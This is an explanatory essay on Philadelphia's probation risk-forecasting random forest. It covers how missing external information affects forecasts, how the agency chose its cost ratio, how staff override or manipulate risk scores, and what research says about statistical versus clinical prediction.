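# Information missing from a criminal-justice risk model: monitoring the live tool and staff overrides of its forecasts

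## How a probation risk tool is used, and what happened in Philadelphia

Probation is a sentence that a person serves in the community, reporting to an officer, instead of in jail. Parole is the same kind of supervision for people who leave prison early. Probation and parole agencies, and some police forces, use statistical models to forecast which people in their charge will commit new crimes. A model's output for one person is a *risk forecast*, either a probability of reoffending or a category such as low, moderate or high. The model calculates it from *predictors*, such as age or the number of prior arrests. *Line staff*, the officers who deal directly with people under supervision, in custody or at intake, can usually learn facts that are not among the predictors. This *external information* often leads them to think a forecast is wrong.

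Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe this happening in Philadelphia, where they built the model that the county's Adult Probation and Parole Department began using in March 2009. Officers started to object almost as soon as they received the forecasts. They would ask, "How can this guy be low risk?" and might cite a ten-year-old conviction for a serious offence in another county, which the model had missed because it did not use other counties' records.

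The department had approached the University of Pennsylvania in mid-2005, when it supervised most people the same way. They came in once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, or about two and a half hours a year, whatever they had done. The department's leaders wanted to base each person's *supervision level* on the likelihood of *recidivism*, which is new offending within a set period. The supervision level is how closely officers watch a person and how often that person must report. Researchers usually measure recidivism by arrests, charges or convictions, and Philadelphia used charges. Richard Berk, a Penn criminologist and statistician, supplied the statistical method. Barnes and Hyatt worked inside the department to build the tool, according to *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), an article from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency that funded the project.

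### From the intake desk to a supervision level

The department had to make the forecast at intake because it often had only an hour or two after a person's sentencing to choose a supervising officer. An intake worker opened a program that pulled the person's charges, jail stays and other details from several databases and sent them to a server holding the model, which returned a risk category in 10 or 15 seconds. The same software recorded the category in the case management system and chose the unit and the officer, so an officer who disagreed with a forecast was disputing an assignment already on file.

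The model is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about a person that a computer derives from old cases with known outcomes. Model C, the third version to go live and the one Barnes and Hyatt describe most fully, had 500 trees and 12 predictors. They built it from nearly 120,000 cases that began between 2002 and 2007. To build each tree, the program finds the question that best sorts the old cases by outcome, then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and so on. At each split it considers only three randomly drawn predictors, which keeps the trees from all coming out alike.

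The first question in one of Model C's trees is whether the person's first adult charge for violence came before about age 26. Later questions on one of its branches concern the age at the first juvenile charge, the time since the last serious offence, the home zip code and the days spent in the city's jails. Partway down that branch, 253 old cases were left. Of these, 89 had led to a serious new offence, 98 to a lesser one and 66 to none, so the program kept splitting them until it reached groups of three. If a new person's details lead to one of those groups, the tree assigns them that group's category.

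An answer based on three old cases is very unreliable by itself, so the forecast combines the answers from all 500 trees. Each answer counts as one vote, and the forecast is the category with the most votes. A tie goes to the higher category.

High risk meant a forecast of at least one serious offence within two years of the start of the case. Serious offences were murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery and sexual crimes. Moderate risk meant new offences but no serious ones, and low risk meant no new offences. The two-year period was a compromise. A longer period would capture more crime, but the builders could learn only from cases that had started at least that long ago. A ten-year forecast would have had to rely on data from people who started supervision more than a decade earlier, under different procedures and in a different economy. The tool made a separate forecast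 for each case, so someone who started three cases in 16 months got three forecasts, which could conflict.

The department then reorganised around the risk categories, which took four or five months and gave nearly everyone under supervision a new officer. Each risk level got its own division, and a fourth division took people whom judges had ordered into particular programmes, whatever their forecast. When McFillin (2016) described the department to the City Council in *Innovation at the Philadelphia APPD*, it had about 45,000 people under supervision and 246 officers with caseloads. Officers in the highest-risk division made weekly contact. The administrative division, evidently the low-risk one, used computers, tablets and mobile devices for much of its reporting.

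### Which errors the agency chose

Any such model makes two kinds of mistake. A *false negative* is a person forecast as safe who reoffends, and a *false positive* is a person forecast as dangerous who does not. Philadelphia's high-risk category counted only serious offences, so someone forecast as high risk who then committed a burglary was a false positive. The *cost ratio* is how many false positives the agency accepts to avoid one false negative. The builders of a random forest can build this ratio into the model, but they need to know it before they start.

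The department's leaders first proposed a ratio of ten false positives to each false negative. A model built to that ratio put far more people in the high-risk category than officers could supervise, and the great majority of them went on to commit no serious offence. After weeks of reviewing caseloads and staffing, the leaders had concluded that the department could handle about 15 percent of its cases as high risk. In an interview for the National Institute of Justice, Barnes said that the share could not go much above 15 or 18 percent. Several more rounds of model building led to a ratio of about 2.6. The cases behind Model C included 11,700 false positives for high risk and 4,468 false negatives. Of the false negatives, 2,220 had been forecast as low risk and the rest as moderate.

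Barnes insisted that the agency's leaders, not statisticians, should make this choice, since the leaders would have to live with the errors. That seems right, though staffing shaped the final number at least as much as anyone's view of how bad each error is. The leaders wanted to err on the side of caution, and they settled on 2.6 because it was about as much caution as their officers could handle, not because anyone had concluded that missing a future robber is 2.6 times as bad as supervising a harmless man too closely.

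The ratio also affects what the labels mean. Because the leaders had accepted many false positives, most people in the high-risk group were not charged with a serious offence within the two years. Such a charge followed in 37.8 percent of the cases forecast as high risk, against about 4.4 percent of the others. An officer who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably do something violent" is reading more into the label than the model supports.

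Researchers who study risk models also use two other measures. *Calibration* is how closely forecasts match outcomes. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent chance of reoffending do reoffend. *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen person who reoffended as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance if it ranks people correctly but doubles everyone's probability. The Philadelphia software gave staff a category but no probability, so an officer could not distinguish a man who had missed the moderate category by a few votes from one whom nearly all 500 trees had placed in the low category.

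### Records the model could not reach

Because staff needed a forecast at the intake desk, the live models could use only predictors from databases that the department's own network could query on the spot. Other city agencies held records of childhood abuse and neglect, foster care, employment, taxes and juvenile incarceration. Barnes and Hyatt thought that many of these might have improved the forecasts, but the intake software could not query them, so they accepted some possible loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. The data could be somewhat out of date. For more than a year, the juvenile records came from an old system that updated once a month, which did no harm because adults' juvenile records rarely change. Where a source was nearly usable, the researchers adapted it themselves. The city's jails sent out admissions and discharges as a daily feed, and the Penn team turned the feed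 into a database.

The model also lacked records from other Pennsylvania counties and other states. The researchers could get samples for building a model, but live access at intake would have taken a great deal of effort, and their tests suggested that outside records would not add appreciably to accuracy. Juvenile charges were also missing at first because the department had not yet negotiated access to them.

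One of Model C's predictors is the number of years since the person's most recent serious charge. The model uses only charges from Philadelphia, and the software enters 100 for anyone with no serious charge there. If the man in the officers' complaint had no serious charges in the city, the model would treat him as having gone 100 years without one, despite his ten-year-old conviction elsewhere.

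The outcome the model forecasts is also limited to Philadelphia, a complication missing from the officers' complaint. A person who usually lives, works and offends outside the city can correctly be forecast as low risk within it, as Hyatt pointed out in the National Institute of Justice article, and still be a serious danger elsewhere. An officer worried about harm anywhere and a forecast of new charges in one county can therefore both be right. Adding out-of-county convictions to the predictors would not fix this unless the agency also counted out-of-county offences among the outcomes. Until it did, comparing forecasts with later Philadelphia charges would not reveal the problem.

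### What the department did about disagreement

An *override* is a staff decision to treat a person at a different risk level from the one the tool gave. It can raise the level, as the officers in Philadelphia wanted, or lower it, for example if an officer learns that a man in the high-risk group has since become too ill to leave his house. A *policy override* is one that agency rules require or allow for a class of cases, such as people convicted of sexual offences. A *discretionary override* is based on an officer's judgment of the individual case. A judge's order sending someone to a drug treatment programme regardless of the forecast is not an override, because staff did not make the decision.

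The department's leaders firmly opposed discretionary overrides and told staff to follow the forecasts "even in the face of the most vehement disagreements", according to Barnes and Hyatt. Over time, objections became fairly rare, and officers came to accept the forecasts as the main factor in a person's supervision level, even if they did not necessarily trust them.

That account of staff acceptance comes from Barnes and Hyatt, who built the tool. They had worked closely with the department for years and thank its managers warmly in their report. They provide no survey of officers or count of complaints. A fall in complaints is also hard to interpret, because the agency's leaders had made it plain that complaining would not change the result. Some officers may have come to accept the tool, while others may have just stopped complaining.

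The builders defended the hard line on grounds of fairness as much as accuracy. Under the old arrangements, two people with the same record could be treated quite differently depending on their officer. Barnes gave the National Institute of Justice the example of an officer who makes someone report more often because he looks like the person who victimised the officer's relative a few months earlier. With the model, everyone with the same data gets the same forecast. Hyatt added that statistical forecasts had consistently done better than gut reactions. Both arguments count against hunches, but they are weaker against an officer who considers a conviction in the next county, which is on record and which any officer could look up. An agency could still treat people equally by adopting a rule that handles such a fact the same way for everybody, as Philadelphia did for one kind of fact.

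Before that, complaints such as "How can this guy be low risk?" had led the department to seek live access to juvenile records, according to Barnes and Hyatt. Negotiations with other city agencies succeeded, and the second version of the model, which went live in April 2010, included juvenile charges. Model C kept only one juvenile predictor, the age at first juvenile charge. It was among the three least useful of the twelve predictors for overall accuracy, but the department's leaders wanted it partly because they expected to have to defend the model to judges and others who would ask about juvenile crime. The same complaints also led the department to request statewide offending data for testing, but none of the three live versions used any statewide data.

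Under the rule, when the tool assigned a new person to low-risk supervision, the officer ran a full criminal records search across several states. If the search found any history of sexual offending, the person moved to moderate supervision. This is an upward policy override. The search is slow, but it happens after intake, when nobody is waiting for the result, and only for people whose supervision level it could change.

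The rule is narrower than the complaint. As Barnes and Hyatt describe it, someone with a ten-year-old robbery in another county would stay at low risk, even though the same search would find the robbery. The rule also applies in some cases where the model already had the information. Model C's predictors included the number of prior charges for sexual offences in Philadelphia, so for a man whose only such charge was local, the rule sets aside a forecast that already reflected the charge. An agency may have good reasons to do that, such as public confidence, but missing information is not one of them. The rule can only raise a person's risk level, because it includes no matching search that might move someone out of the high-risk group. Barnes and Hyatt do not report how many people the rule moved or what became of them.

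Barnes and Hyatt place all of this under the last of the twelve steps they recommend to other agencies, monitoring the results of the live forecasts. In Philadelphia, senior managers constantly reviewed the forecasts, the size of the caseloads in each division, and whether the new kinds of supervision were having the intended effect on offending. To measure that effect, the department ran randomised trials that assigned people with the same forecast to different supervision by chance. Barnes and Hyatt advise that, after some months of monitoring, an agency may want to change how it uses the forecasts and may want rules for when staff should override them. They leave the content of such rules to each agency. They describe no procedure for recording an officer's objection when it arises and checking two years later whether the officer was right.

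Such a check would be difficult because the supervision level can itself change a person's offending or recorded offending. This change is the *supervision effect*. If an officer moves a man from low to moderate supervision and he stays out of trouble, the officer may have been wrong about him, or the extra supervision may have worked. Closer supervision can also increase recorded offending, because officers who see someone every week notice more of what he does wrong. The National Institute of Justice article states that the project did not examine whether intense supervision had stopped some high-risk people from committing serious crimes.

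### The tool after 2012

The department went on using the tool for years. McFillin told the City Council in 2016 that officers were pairing the "world-renowned UPENN Risk Tool" with a separate assessment of each person's needs. The following year the department's head, Charles Hoyt, told reporters that staff assessed the tool annually and that it was "performing as expected", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How computers are predicting crime* (2017). He also said that it no longer used zip code, which had been one of the stronger predictors in Model C, so the department must have altered or replaced that version by then. Generocity (2017), a local news site, dates the Penn team's work on the tool to between 2006 and 2014, which would fit a later model.

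Little else is public about that later version. Hoyt declined to give the reporters a full list of predictors or any of the annual assessments, and a court spokesman refused to release the forecasts for two men, one accused of a killing and the other dead after a fatal shooting spree. Berk was surprised by the secrecy and thought it unwise. The head of the city's public defenders said she did not know which factors the tool used. People under supervision were no better informed. The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020) describes Darnell Gates, who had to report weekly after his release from jail in 2018 and learned only from the newspaper's interviewer that an algorithm had put him at high risk. Until then, he could not have pointed out anything the forecast left out. His visits later dropped to every two weeks and then to once a month, and no one told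 him why. The reason could have been a downward override, a routine easing of conditions or a new forecast.

By then, people also disputed what else the department was using the forecasts for. A detainer is an order that keeps someone on probation in jail after a new arrest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a former officer, who had worked at the department for 11 years until 2017, stated in an affidavit that the department automatically lodged detainers for high-risk people. A county spokesman denied this to The New York Times and said that supervisors reviewed every detainer. Berk said that he had not designed the tool for that decision, and that "the warranty doesn't apply" when an agency moves an algorithm from one decision to another. If the former officer is right, the cost ratio was wrong for how the department was using the tool. The leaders had settled on 2.6 when a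 false positive meant some wasted officer time and an unneeded weekly visit, both much less harmful than keeping someone in jail.

Later evidence about the tool is sparse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's June 2021 editorial *Is probation the key to gun violence prevention?* still complained that probation used "a secret algorithm". The First Judicial District of Pennsylvania's *2023 First Judicial District Annual Report* counts the department's office visits, phone calls and warrants but doesn't mention a risk tool, so it is unclear whether the department still uses one. The report lists 22,533 people on probation at the end of 2023, about half the 2016 figure. Unless the number of officers fell just as fast, the department could now supervise a larger share of those people closely, and the staffing limit that brought the cost ratio down from ten to 2.6 would be less tight.

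## What a missing fact does to a forecast

The Philadelphia officers thought that a ten-year-old conviction in another county made a low-risk forecast wrong. Whether it did depends on what the forecast estimates, which is the probability of an outcome Y given all the predictors X, written P(Y|X). For a 34-year-old with two past jail stays and no serious charge in the city, P(Y|X) is the share of people with those same details who go on to commit a serious offence. The forecast for one person is therefore based on how similar people turned out. Berk (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, compares this to forecasting who will develop heart disease or default on a mortgage.

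*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, uses the letter U for facts that a person can see but a model cannot, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. It also allows for noise, meaning things that sway human judgment but have little to do with the outcome, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. An officer who interviews someone is exposed to both and can't always tell them apart.

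Some of the old cases behind the model had the missing fact too, so the forecast already reflects it in part. It is a weighted average of two rates:

P(Y|X) = P(U|X) × P(Y|X, U) + P(not U|X) × P(Y|X, not U)

Suppose that 100 people have identical predictors and that 20 of them have a conviction in another county. Five of those 20 go on to commit a serious offence, and so do five of the other 80. The model gives all 100 the same forecast, 10 percent. It is perfectly calibrated, because ten of the 100 offend, but its AUC is lower because it cannot separate the 20 people whose rate is 25 percent from the 80 whose rate is about 6 percent. An agency that checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, and according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies check even calibration.

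Learning about the conviction is useful only if it changes what the agency does. If the agency closely supervises people whose risk is 20 percent or higher, the 20 people with convictions should move to close supervision. If the threshold is 30 percent, the officer should not change their supervision, even though the new information is accurate.

The calibration in this example also depends on the mix of people staying the same. Berk's instructions for random forests assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. If the number of people with convictions elsewhere rose from 20 in every 100 to 40, the model would still forecast 10 percent, but the true rate would be nearly 14.

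### When other predictors already carry the fact

An out-of-county conviction justifies a higher forecast only if people who have one get into more trouble than people of the same age with the same number of jail stays and the same age at first offence. An officer may have noticed only that they get into more trouble than people in general. People with convictions elsewhere may well have longer records in Philadelphia too, and the model has already raised their forecasts for that. If the outside conviction adds no predictive information once the local record is known, P(Y|X, U) equals P(Y|X), and an officer who raises the forecast counts the same criminal history twice. The risk of double counting is smallest for someone whose whole record is elsewhere, like the man in the officers' complaint.

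Barnes and Hyatt's test of Model B, the second live version, shows how predictors can overlap. One of the model's 48 predictors was the number of past warrants for absconding, which means disappearing from supervision. Such warrants would seriously worry a probation officer, yet the model would have lost less than 2 percent of its accuracy without this predictor. The other predictors included missed court dates and earlier spells on probation, which probably provided much of the same information.

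A test of Model C replaced each predictor's values in turn with random numbers and measured how far accuracy fell. Scrambling the most important predictor, the number of past jail stays, reduced overall accuracy by 4.7 percent. Scrambling the age at first juvenile charge had little effect on overall accuracy but reduced the accuracy of high-risk forecasts by 5.4 percent, and scrambling current age reduced it by more than 11 percent. An agency that had looked only at the overall figures might have dropped the juvenile predictor and done the most damage to the high-risk forecasts, which it cared about most. The method probably overstates the effect of leaving out a predictor, because a model rebuilt without it could rely more on related ones.

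Another reason overall accuracy is a poor guide to rare facts is that they affect few people. If one person in 100 has a certain fact in his past, learning it about everyone cannot raise accuracy by more than one percentage point, even if it corrects every one of those people's forecasts. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that absconding warrants might matter a great deal for a small group, such as young people with drug offences who have been on probation three or more times. Similarly, their finding that records from outside Philadelphia did not appreciably improve the model is good evidence that the model was not badly wrong about people in general, but it doesn't rule out large errors for a few of them.

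### Broken legs

The best-known defence of overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who was otherwise a strong advocate of formulas. In his example from the 1950s, an equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight. We then learn that he has broken his leg, so we should expect him to stay at home. The equation's forecast, P(Y|X), is 0.9, but once we include the broken leg, U, the probability P(Y|X, U) is close to zero.

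Meehl also pointed out that facts like a broken leg are unusual. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg nearly always keeps people at home, so the other predictors hardly matter. An out-of-county conviction is also easy to check, but its effect is much less certain. Even in Philadelphia's high-risk group, most people did not commit a serious offence within two years. A man's age and recent record also still matter after an officer has found the old conviction.

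In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones. They said people who made fewer exceptions might beat the formula, but thought nobody had studied this adequately.

That argument drew on decades of research comparing *statistical prediction* with *clinical prediction*. Grove and Meehl describe the statistical method as using an equation, a graph or a table to reach a probability, and the clinical method as relying on a person's impression. Meehl's 1954 book covered 20 studies, and in all but one the statistical method was at least as accurate. Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues, in *Training to See Risk*, consider the debate "long since over" and cite two later reviews. One, of 136 studies, found statistical predictions 10 percent more accurate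 on average. The other, of 67 studies, found an advantage of 13 percent in general and 17 percent for violence and other crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less sure. They find mixed results when researchers compare algorithms with judges, partly because experiments leave out much of what a judge in a courtroom would know.

That difference in information matters for overrides. Meehl's rule was that a fair comparison between a person and a model gives both the same data, and an officer with an external fact has data the model lacks. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, explain how to read studies that break this rule. If a person who knows more than the model predicts better, the extra information may be the reason, and the model might have outperformed the person if it had had that information too. If the model predicts better despite knowing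 less, the result is much stronger evidence for statistical prediction.

In an example from Pennsylvania's state parole board, interviewers met 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978 and rated their prospects, including their risk of future crime. The board decided 743 of the cases, granted parole in 84.7 percent of them, and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed by the board's definition. The interviewers had met the men and seen their files, but none of their ratings predicted failure. The highest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22.

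The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers. Nobody could follow up the prisoners who were not released, most of whom the interviewers had advised against releasing, so some of the interviewers' best judgments may be missing from the results. But the board released so many people that this can hardly explain the whole difference. The formula didn't predict well either, since a correlation of 0.22 leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

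Dawes and colleagues also report on the arrangement closest to an override, in which people see the formula's answer and may change it. In one experiment, people had to say which of two players had won a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups would have done better by always using it. The experts were more likely to remember the actual winner, which is nearly the best outside information a person could have, but departing from the rule still hurt their accuracy more than it helped. An earlier study of psychiatric diagnosis had a similar result. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tested this arrangement in only a few settings, and guessing who won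 old baseball awards is very different from supervising someone for months.

Some results, mostly from medicine, point the other way. In a 1989 study, a hospital doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. By 1991 a new version, APACHE-III, predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did. Dawes and colleagues conclude more generally that when a person notices something useful, a model can often include it and predict at least as well. A study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, then incurable, supports this. Pathologists rated each patient's biopsy on nine features and also rated its overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings had some success, which shows that the pathologists noticed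 useful features but combined them poorly.

A probation agency could follow that example by having officers record what they notice and letting a model weigh it. This doesn't work for very rare facts. If only ten people in 120,000 old cases had become too ill to leave the house, no model could learn much from them, even if somebody had recorded the illness. A person can still reason that someone that ill is unlikely to rob anyone. Oleson and colleagues, who favour statistical tools, accept that these tools don't handle exceptional circumstances particularly well. This is the strongest case for discretionary overrides, but it covers far fewer people than officers' complaints usually do, and convictions in neighbouring counties fall outside it because they are common enough for a model to learn from.

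### A worked example from Philadelphia

The Philadelphia figures show how strong a missing fact must be to change a forecast. Barnes and Hyatt tested Model C on 15,088 cases that began in 2001, none of which they had used to build it. The cases predate the tool, so its forecasts had not affected anyone's supervision. A serious offence followed within two years in 443 of the 8,874 cases the model placed at low risk (5.0 percent), 435 of the 3,961 at moderate risk (11.0 percent) and 472 of the 2,253 at high risk (20.9 percent).

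That last figure is far below the 37.8 percent for the cases behind the model. Barnes and Hyatt suggest the drop in accuracy may come from slight differences between the two groups of cases. Another possible reason is that more than a third of the people in the data used to build the model had several cases, so the software could build a tree from one case and test it on another from the same person.

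Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of the low-risk cases involve an out-of-county conviction, and that these people commit serious offences at three times the rate of the other low-risk people. If the rate for the others is r, then 0.1 × 3r + 0.9 × r must equal the low-risk group's overall rate of 5.0 percent. That makes r about 4.2 percent and the rate for people with the conviction about 12.5 percent, which is close to the moderate-risk group's rate and far below the high-risk group's. If they committed serious offences at twice the others' rate instead, their rate would be about 9.1 percent, which is below the moderate-risk group's average but closer to it than to the low-risk group's.

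How common the conviction is also matters. The table gives the rate of serious offending among low-risk people who have it, under different assumptions.

| Share of the low-risk group with the conviction | Twice the others' rate | Three times | Six and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.9% | 14.7% | 30.8% |
| 10 percent | 9.1% | 12.5% | 20.9% |
| 30 percent | 7.7% | 9.4% | 12.2% |

The more common the fact, the less it raises a person's forecast, because the group's 5.0 percent rate already reflects more people like him. An officer who wants to move a man from low to high because of one old conviction is making a very strong claim. If 10 percent of the group has such a conviction, those people would have to offend at about six and a half times the others' rate to match the high-risk group.

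The example simplifies a good deal. It treats everyone with an outside conviction alike, although a robbery last year and a theft in 1985 are very different. It counts only offences charged in Philadelphia, so it would miss someone who keeps offending in the other county. It also compares people with each group's average rate, but Model C does not assign categories by that rate. The model counts votes from trees that its builders weighted to reflect the cost ratio, so neither 11.0 nor 20.9 percent is a threshold. Moderate risk also officially means a forecast of new but less serious offences. In the 2001 cases, 52 percent of the moderate group had a new charge of some kind, against 25 percent of the low group. A conviction that triples a man's chance of a serious offence might raise his chance of a minor one much less.

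### Searching in one direction

If 12.5 percent is the right figure for people in the low-risk group with a conviction, then 4.2 percent is the right figure for everyone else in the group. A search that finds no conviction should therefore lower a person's forecast, but an officer who finds nothing is unlikely to ask for that change.

If staff raise the forecast to 12.5 percent for the 887 people with a conviction and leave the other 7,987 at 5.0 percent, the forecasts add up to about 509 serious offences, when only 443 took place. The total is now 15 percent too high, even though every upward correction was right. Lowering the other forecasts to 4.2 percent would bring the total back to 443.

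Philadelphia's lowest category was low risk, so a clean search could not have changed a low-risk person's category. Searching only the low-risk group, as staff did under the rule on sexual offences, is a problem because people can then move only to a higher risk category. Some people at moderate or high risk would also have clean records elsewhere, a new job or an illness, but nobody is looking for those facts. Moving all 887 people up would increase the moderate group from 26 to 32 percent of cases, above the 25 to 30 percent the department had planned for.

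Dawes and colleagues describe a test of whether this kind of search is worth doing. Dawes worked in the University of Oregon's psychology department, which screened graduate applicants by grades and test scores. The year after working out a cut-off, he told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only the applicants who had passed it. He then secretly included some who had failed it but had a particular strength that their scores did not reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, another above it had a comparable one. The same is probably true of probation. A low-risk man's old conviction looks alarming by itself, but some people at moderate risk have old convictions elsewhere as well as worse records in the city.

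### Adding caution twice

Officers also raise forecasts as a precaution, without any new fact, but the model may already include that caution. Suppose a false positive carries a loss of 1, a false negative carries a loss of C, and a person's chance of a serious offence is p. Treating him as high risk has an expected loss of 1 − p, because that is the chance that close supervision turns out to be unnecessary. Not doing so has an expected loss of C × p. High-risk supervision therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/(1 + C).

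If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. At a cost ratio of 2.6 it falls to about 28 percent, and at the ratio of ten that Philadelphia's leaders first proposed it falls to about 9 percent. These are not the department's real thresholds, because its model counts votes and its 2.6 is the total number of false positives divided by the total number of false negatives. But the same reasoning applies. An officer who sees a 15 percent chance of a serious offence and moves the man to high risk "to be safe" is using a cost ratio of about 5.7. The agency's leaders have already decided how cautious to be, and the officer is adding more caution on top of that. In Philadelphia, the software added still more by sending tied votes to the higher category.

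An officer may therefore override a forecast because of a new fact, which changes p, or out of caution, which changes the line. If the line is wrong, it is wrong for everybody, so it should be fixed in the model. Philadelphia's leaders moved the line in the model as they grew more comfortable with their high-risk caseload. On the 2001 cases, Model A would have placed 12.0 percent at high risk and Model C 14.9 percent. The share of serious offenders whom the model identified rose from 29.9 to 35.0 percent, while the share of high-risk forecasts that proved right fell from 22.3 to 20.9 percent. The leaders could see both the gain and the loss from the extra caution, which nobody can do when each officer adds a margin of their own.

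Oleson and colleagues offer some evidence that officers lean this way. At training sessions in 2010 and 2011, 1,087 federal probation officers watched a 24-minute mock interview with a man in his fifties who had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges. He now had a job and a stable home, and was off drugs. The federal risk tool rated him "low/moderate", the second of four levels. Using their own judgment, half the officers rated him one level higher and another 17 percent chose the top level. The next day, after training on the tool, 91 percent of officers agreed with the tool's rating.

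This was a single case, and the "correct" answer was the tool's own, so it doesn't prove that the officers were wrong about the man. The trainers had also not defined the four levels, and some officers may have meant something different by "moderate". Still, Oleson and colleagues' explanation is believable. An officer who misses a dangerous person can expect an inquiry, while one who supervises a harmless person too closely faces almost no consequences. Close supervision does take up the agency's staff time, and some research suggests that it can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend.

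### Three ways a fact can be missing

Gaps in a model's information differ, and so do their effects on a forecast, but staff tend to describe them all as information the model lacked.

Sometimes the model uses a predictor but has a missing or wrong value for one person. A Philadelphia robbery charge might be filed under a misspelled name, or the birth date might be wrong, which Berk notes can happen when police ask for the date instead of reading it from a driving licence. How much this affects the forecast depends on the predictor. In Model C the chance of a high-risk forecast drops steeply up to about age 27 and then stays much the same until 40, so a five-year error could change the forecast for a 20-year-old but probably wouldn't for a 33-year-old man. Correcting the record and running the model again is not really an override, because nobody is disagreeing with the model. If the same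 errors were just as common in the old cases, the model's average forecasts would still be right, but they may not be if a data feed breaks after the model goes live.

An out-of-county conviction in Philadelphia is different because the model never used such records for anybody, and the software worked as its builders intended. The forecast is a fair average over people with and without the conviction, so everything above about P(Y|X, U) applies. The same is true of an officer's impression of someone's remorse, though two officers may not agree on it. To find out whether such a fact deserves any weight, an agency needs to know it about many people, including those who gave no cause for concern. An agency can also use statistical tests to check whether staff have useful information that a model lacks.

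Other facts do not exist yet when the model makes its forecast. A man may lose his job or start drinking again three months into probation. Dawes and colleagues mention the old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first few days out of prison, which nobody could have predicted. Such events are one reason why even good models leave so much unexplained. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.73. Officers may not have the missing information either. The intake forecast averaged over people who would relapse and people who wouldn't, so it was not wrong when it was made, but it is out of date once the man starts drinking again.

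A forecast also becomes outdated when a person stays out of trouble. Someone who has gone 18 months without a new charge has only six months left of the two years the forecast covered, and his chance of a serious offence in that time is lower than it was at the start for the full two years. In Philadelphia the tool made a new forecast only when a person started a new case, so it never updated the forecast for someone who had no new case.

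## Surveys, interviews and observation: why staff disagree with scores

Staff also depart from forecasts when they haven't found any information missing from the model. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed staff to learn why, and a few have spent months watching them work. Most of the probation tools in these studies differ from Philadelphia's because an officer supplies much of the information behind the score, by interviewing the person and filling in a form. The score usually covers *needs* as well as risk. Needs are problems linked to offending that an agency might address, such as drug use.

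Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, asked Australian probation and parole staff how they used such tools. They emailed 125 people, and 75 replied. About a third admitted completing assessments carelessly, and a quarter had minimised, exaggerated or manipulated information, according to Colorado Probation's 2018 research brief on the survey. More than half had made stricter or more lenient decisions than the tool recommended.

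A quarter of 75 is only about 19 people. The figures are shares of staff, so they don't show how many cases were affected. The last figure also combines upward and downward departures. All of the figures may well be too low, since people who ignore the rules have little reason to answer a survey about compliance.

Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, found something similar in a national survey of front-line staff in the United States. Staff mostly filled in the tools when they had to. Miller and Maloney also grouped the tool users by their survey answers. About half completed the tool carefully and honestly and tended to base their decisions on it. The rest completed it only as a formality and often made decisions that did not match the result, and some of them manipulated the answers they entered.

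Not every study finds such a gap. For *Juvenile Probation Officer Decision-Making in a Reforming State*, Miller and Palmer surveyed juvenile probation officers in Pennsylvania, describing imaginary young people and asking what the officers would do. The officers' decisions followed the young person's risk and needs, whatever the offence. By then the state had spent several years getting staff to use its tool. But officers can't be blamed for reoffending when the client is imaginary, so they may follow the tool more closely in a survey than at work.

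### Overriding a score or changing the answers

In an open override, the officer leaves the score unchanged and records a different supervision level, ideally with a reason. The manual for the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk and needs tool, encourages trained staff to document unusual features of a case that may justify departing from the score, as Harris (2006) notes in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment*.

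An officer who changes answers until the score matches their own judgment leaves no record of disagreeing with the tool. Suppose a man scores just below the line for moderate risk, and his officer, who thinks he is dangerous, rates his attitudes as worse than they are. The file shows a moderate forecast that the officer followed. If the man stays out of trouble, a later review will count the forecast as a false positive by the tool, although accurate answers would have put him at low risk. If the agency uses its files to rebuild the model, the false answer will be part of the data for the new version.

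Manipulation can be hard to tell from honest scoring. Harris points out that some items, such as impulsivity and attitudes, require judgment. An officer who already believes a man is dangerous may sincerely see his attitudes as worse. Philadelphia's software took its predictors from databases, so staff had much less opportunity to influence the result.

Staff can also accept the score and the official supervision level but supervise the person differently. Viglione (2015), in *Bridging the Research/Practice Gap*, saw this often in one US state, where she observed and interviewed 200 staff in 12 probation offices during about 1,085 hours of fieldwork between 2012 and 2014. The agency's policy was to move low-risk people from office visits to telephone monitoring, in which they checked in by calling an automated system that recognised their voices.

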